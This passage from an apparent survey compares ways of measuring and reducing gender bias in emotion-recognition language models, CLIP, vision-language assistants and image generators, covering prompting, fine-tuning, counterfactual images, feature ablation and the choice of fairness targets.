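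Meister and colleagues would rather have developers decide which gender cues are acceptable for a given use. They mention training a separate classifier for each group as one option. Such a system has to infer each person's gender from appearance before choosing a classifier, which is a serious drawback for anyone whose gender it gets wrong.

### Prompting or training?

Most people who use a current model can't retrain it, so the easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with training. They used captions of pictures from EMOTIC, a collection whose annotators chose from 26 emotions. Each caption describes who is in the picture, what they are doing, and where. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,000 captions, with a man, a woman or a person of unstated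 gender as the subject, and asked language models to pick the likely emotions.

For each emotion, the study tested whether a model chose it significantly more often for one gender. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant differences, GPT-4o mini and Mistral showed one each, and LLaMA showed two. With 26 tests per model, one or two significant results are weak evidence of bias.

Herbert and colleagues then tried four remedies on Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

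- They added the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the prompt.
- They put two example captions in the prompt that differed only in gender and had the same emotions.
- They asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering, with a worked example.
- They fine-tuned it on 100 other captions, each in a male and a female version with identical emotion labels.

The last two columns of the table are derived from their results. The sum covers the chi-squared statistics for all 26 emotions. A model that ignored gender would score zero, because the men's and women's captions differ only in gender.

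| Mistral with | Emotions with a significant difference | Sum of chi-squared | Extra labels for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 23.4 | 3.0% |
| Instruction | 1 | 19.2 | 2.3% |
| Examples | 5 | 44.9 | 1.9% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 22.6 | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 8.1 | 0.5% |

Going from one significant emotion to none could easily be luck, but the sum is better evidence that fine-tuning helped. It fell by two-thirds even though the fine-tuned model gave almost twice as many labels as the original, which would normally make differences easier to detect. The examples made the associations worse. They also led the model to give more labels, but that can't be the whole reason, since the fine-tuned model gave even more.

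Herbert and colleagues report no accuracy figures. They compared each model's answers for men with its answers for women, not with the annotators' labels, so a model that returned the same five emotions for every caption would appear perfectly fair. It is therefore unclear whether fine-tuning made Mistral more or less accurate as well as fairer.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Mistral only on captions about women and another only on captions about men, then gave both the same captions with gender removed. The copies differed significantly on more than half of the emotions. The copy trained on women chose "suffering" 79 times and "disquietment" 76 times, while the copy trained on men chose them 20 and 188 times. This shows how much 200 captions can change a model, but not that gender caused the difference. Copies trained on two random samples of captions about women might also have differed,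 and the study didn't test this.

For models that see pictures, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) also found that fine-tuning gave the best balance between reducing bias and keeping performance. Updating all the parameters of the language component reduced bias more and cost more performance, while training a small add-on did less of both. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about a person's character, skills or occupation, and the training minimised

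$$|p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

Making a model give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each treats men and women alike, because the model is equally undecided about everyone. But it leaves no probability for "unsure", which is the right answer when a photograph can't show whether someone is moody. Applying the same formula to "is this person cooking?" would leave the system unable to recognize the activity, which is its purpose.

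### Gender-swapped training pictures

Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned with counterfactual data, meaning pairs of examples that differ only in gender. The same idea works with pictures. If every photograph of a cook appears once with a man and once with a woman, everything else in the photograph is equally common for both, including details nobody labelled, such as children. This is why counterfactual pairs can succeed where balancing the labels fails.

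In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) edited 606,041 web photographs this way. One network detected the people and another detected their visible skin. An image generator then repainted only those areas as a man's or a woman's, leaving clothes and background unchanged. The researchers also changed gendered words in the captions, such as "actress" to "actor", then fine-tuned CLIP on different mixtures of real and edited photographs.

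The table gives CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, and the share of photographs of men and women that matched "a photo of a person" better than a phrase naming their gender.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | "Person" preferred, men | "Person" preferred, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 73% | 5% |
| Real men and real women | 70.0% | 39% | 9% |
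| Real men, and women made from them | 69.2% | 99% | 98% |
| Real women, and men made from them | 69.1% | 100% | 85% |
| All real and edited pictures | 63.3% | 3% | 7% |

The original CLIP matched pictures of men better with a gender-neutral phrase and pictures of women better with a gendered one. Adding images of women made from the men's photographs removed that difference and lowered ImageNet accuracy by one point. Using every picture lowered accuracy by seven points. It also narrowed the gap between men and women, but only because CLIP now matched almost everyone better with a gendered phrase.

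Sirotkin and colleagues found mixed results for occupations. The original CLIP's recall for nurses and dancers differed by more than seven points between men and women. Fine-tuning on real pictures of both genders increased the total gap across occupations, while most mixtures of real and edited pictures reduced it. One model trained only on edited pictures almost eliminated the gaps for doctors, patients and nurses, but it recognised just 29.5% of men as men. The researchers didn't test emotions or everyday activities such as cooking.

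The image generator also has its own stereotypes. It sometimes added makeup to women and beards to men, and it gave everyone in a picture the same gender, so a man and a woman cooking together became two men or two women. Repainting can also require a lot of computing. When Hirota and colleagues repainted people in training pictures, they made 30 versions per gender, which took six high-end graphics processors 72 hours.

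### Switching off internal features

Editing a model's internal numbers avoids both retraining and new pictures. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, did this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's list of numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero, so that a single entry more often stands for one recognisable thing. An and colleagues looked for entries that were active for at least 90% of the examples of one gender but not of the other. They set the strongest of these to zero, converted the list back to its original form $\hat{v}$, and mixed it with the original numbers $v$:

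$$v' = \alpha \hat{v} + (1-\alpha)v$$

They usually set $\alpha$ to 0.6.

To test this on CLIP, they searched 10,954 cropped faces with phrases about 33 activities and measured how over-represented the more common gender was in the results, using MaxSkew multiplied by 100. In the smaller of two versions of CLIP, editing the text network lowered the skew from 19.8 to 14.2, which means the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 faces fell from roughly 61% to 58%. Editing the image network barely changed the skew (20.0). In the larger version, editing the image network lowered the skew from 23.2 to 17.2, but editing the text network raised it to 26.9. A developer would therefore have to test both edits on every model.

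At the usual strength, accuracy on an easy test with ten kinds of object stayed above 97%. At full strength, editing the text network lowered accuracy from over 99% to 88%, and editing the image network lowered it to 59%. The share of questions that LLaVA answered differently for men and women fell from 62% to 50% with no loss on a general test. At full strength, the share fell to 41%, but the general test score dropped by a fifth.

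One check by An and colleagues undermines the explanation for the image network. Switching off that network's gender entries gave a gender skew of 13.9, and switching off random entries gave 14.1, so nearly all of any reduction must come from rebuilding the numbers, not from removing gender. The entries chosen for age and race did have clear effects of their own, and they report that the text network's gender entries affected only gender bias.

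Less interpretable methods did better on the activity phrases. SANER, which neutralises the text features only when a phrase doesn't mention gender, reached 7.7 on the smaller CLIP. This limit is sensible, since someone who searches for "a woman cooking" should still find women.

### Which target?

Zhao and colleagues call $b^*$ the "desired" ratio, and their method doesn't require it to come from the training data. A developer could also set it to the real-world share or to one half. The choice matters for sport, where women and girls were 30% of the people playing in Harrison and colleagues' pictures, compared with about 45% of the adults who take part in England.

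Suppose a system labels the gender of 1,000 people playing sport, 300 of them women, and could otherwise label them all correctly. Suppose also that an image generator draws 20 people playing sport.

| Target | Women's share | People the labelling system must mislabel | Women among the 20 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the data | 30% | 0 | 6 |
| Match the world | 45% | 150 | 9 |
| Equalise | 50% | 200 | 10 |

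If the labelling system has to match a target share of women and men that differs from the true share in the pictures, it must mislabel some people. Matching the training data is harmless here only because the test pictures have the same mix. On photographs from a women's tournament, it would be the worst of the three targets. A better aim is to label each person's gender correctly, with equal error rates for women and men.

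A generated person has no true gender, so accuracy can't determine what gender ratio a generator should produce. Matching the ratio in the data is hard to defend, because the 30% figure reflects which photographs people took and collected. Matching the ratio in the world requires choosing a country, a year and a definition of the activity. Most of the people cooking in imSitu are women, but most American chefs are men.

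*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compares image generators' output with labour statistics as well as with an even split. Across all models, men appeared in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones, which exaggerates the real differences. The model with the highest fairness scores weakened the stereotypes and came close to showing men and women equally often, but this is an error in the other direction if the images are meant to match the workforce. Men's overall share ranged from 46.7% to 73.3% between models, so developers evidently have considerable control over it.

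For emotions, Herbert and colleagues chose an even split partly because no objective distribution of emotions by gender exists. They stress that the split is a reference point, not a claim about how people feel. An even split is reasonable for their captions, where only the gender changes. It would be a poor target for photographs in which the men scowl more often, because the system would have to miss some of the men's scowls or label women as angry when they show no anger.
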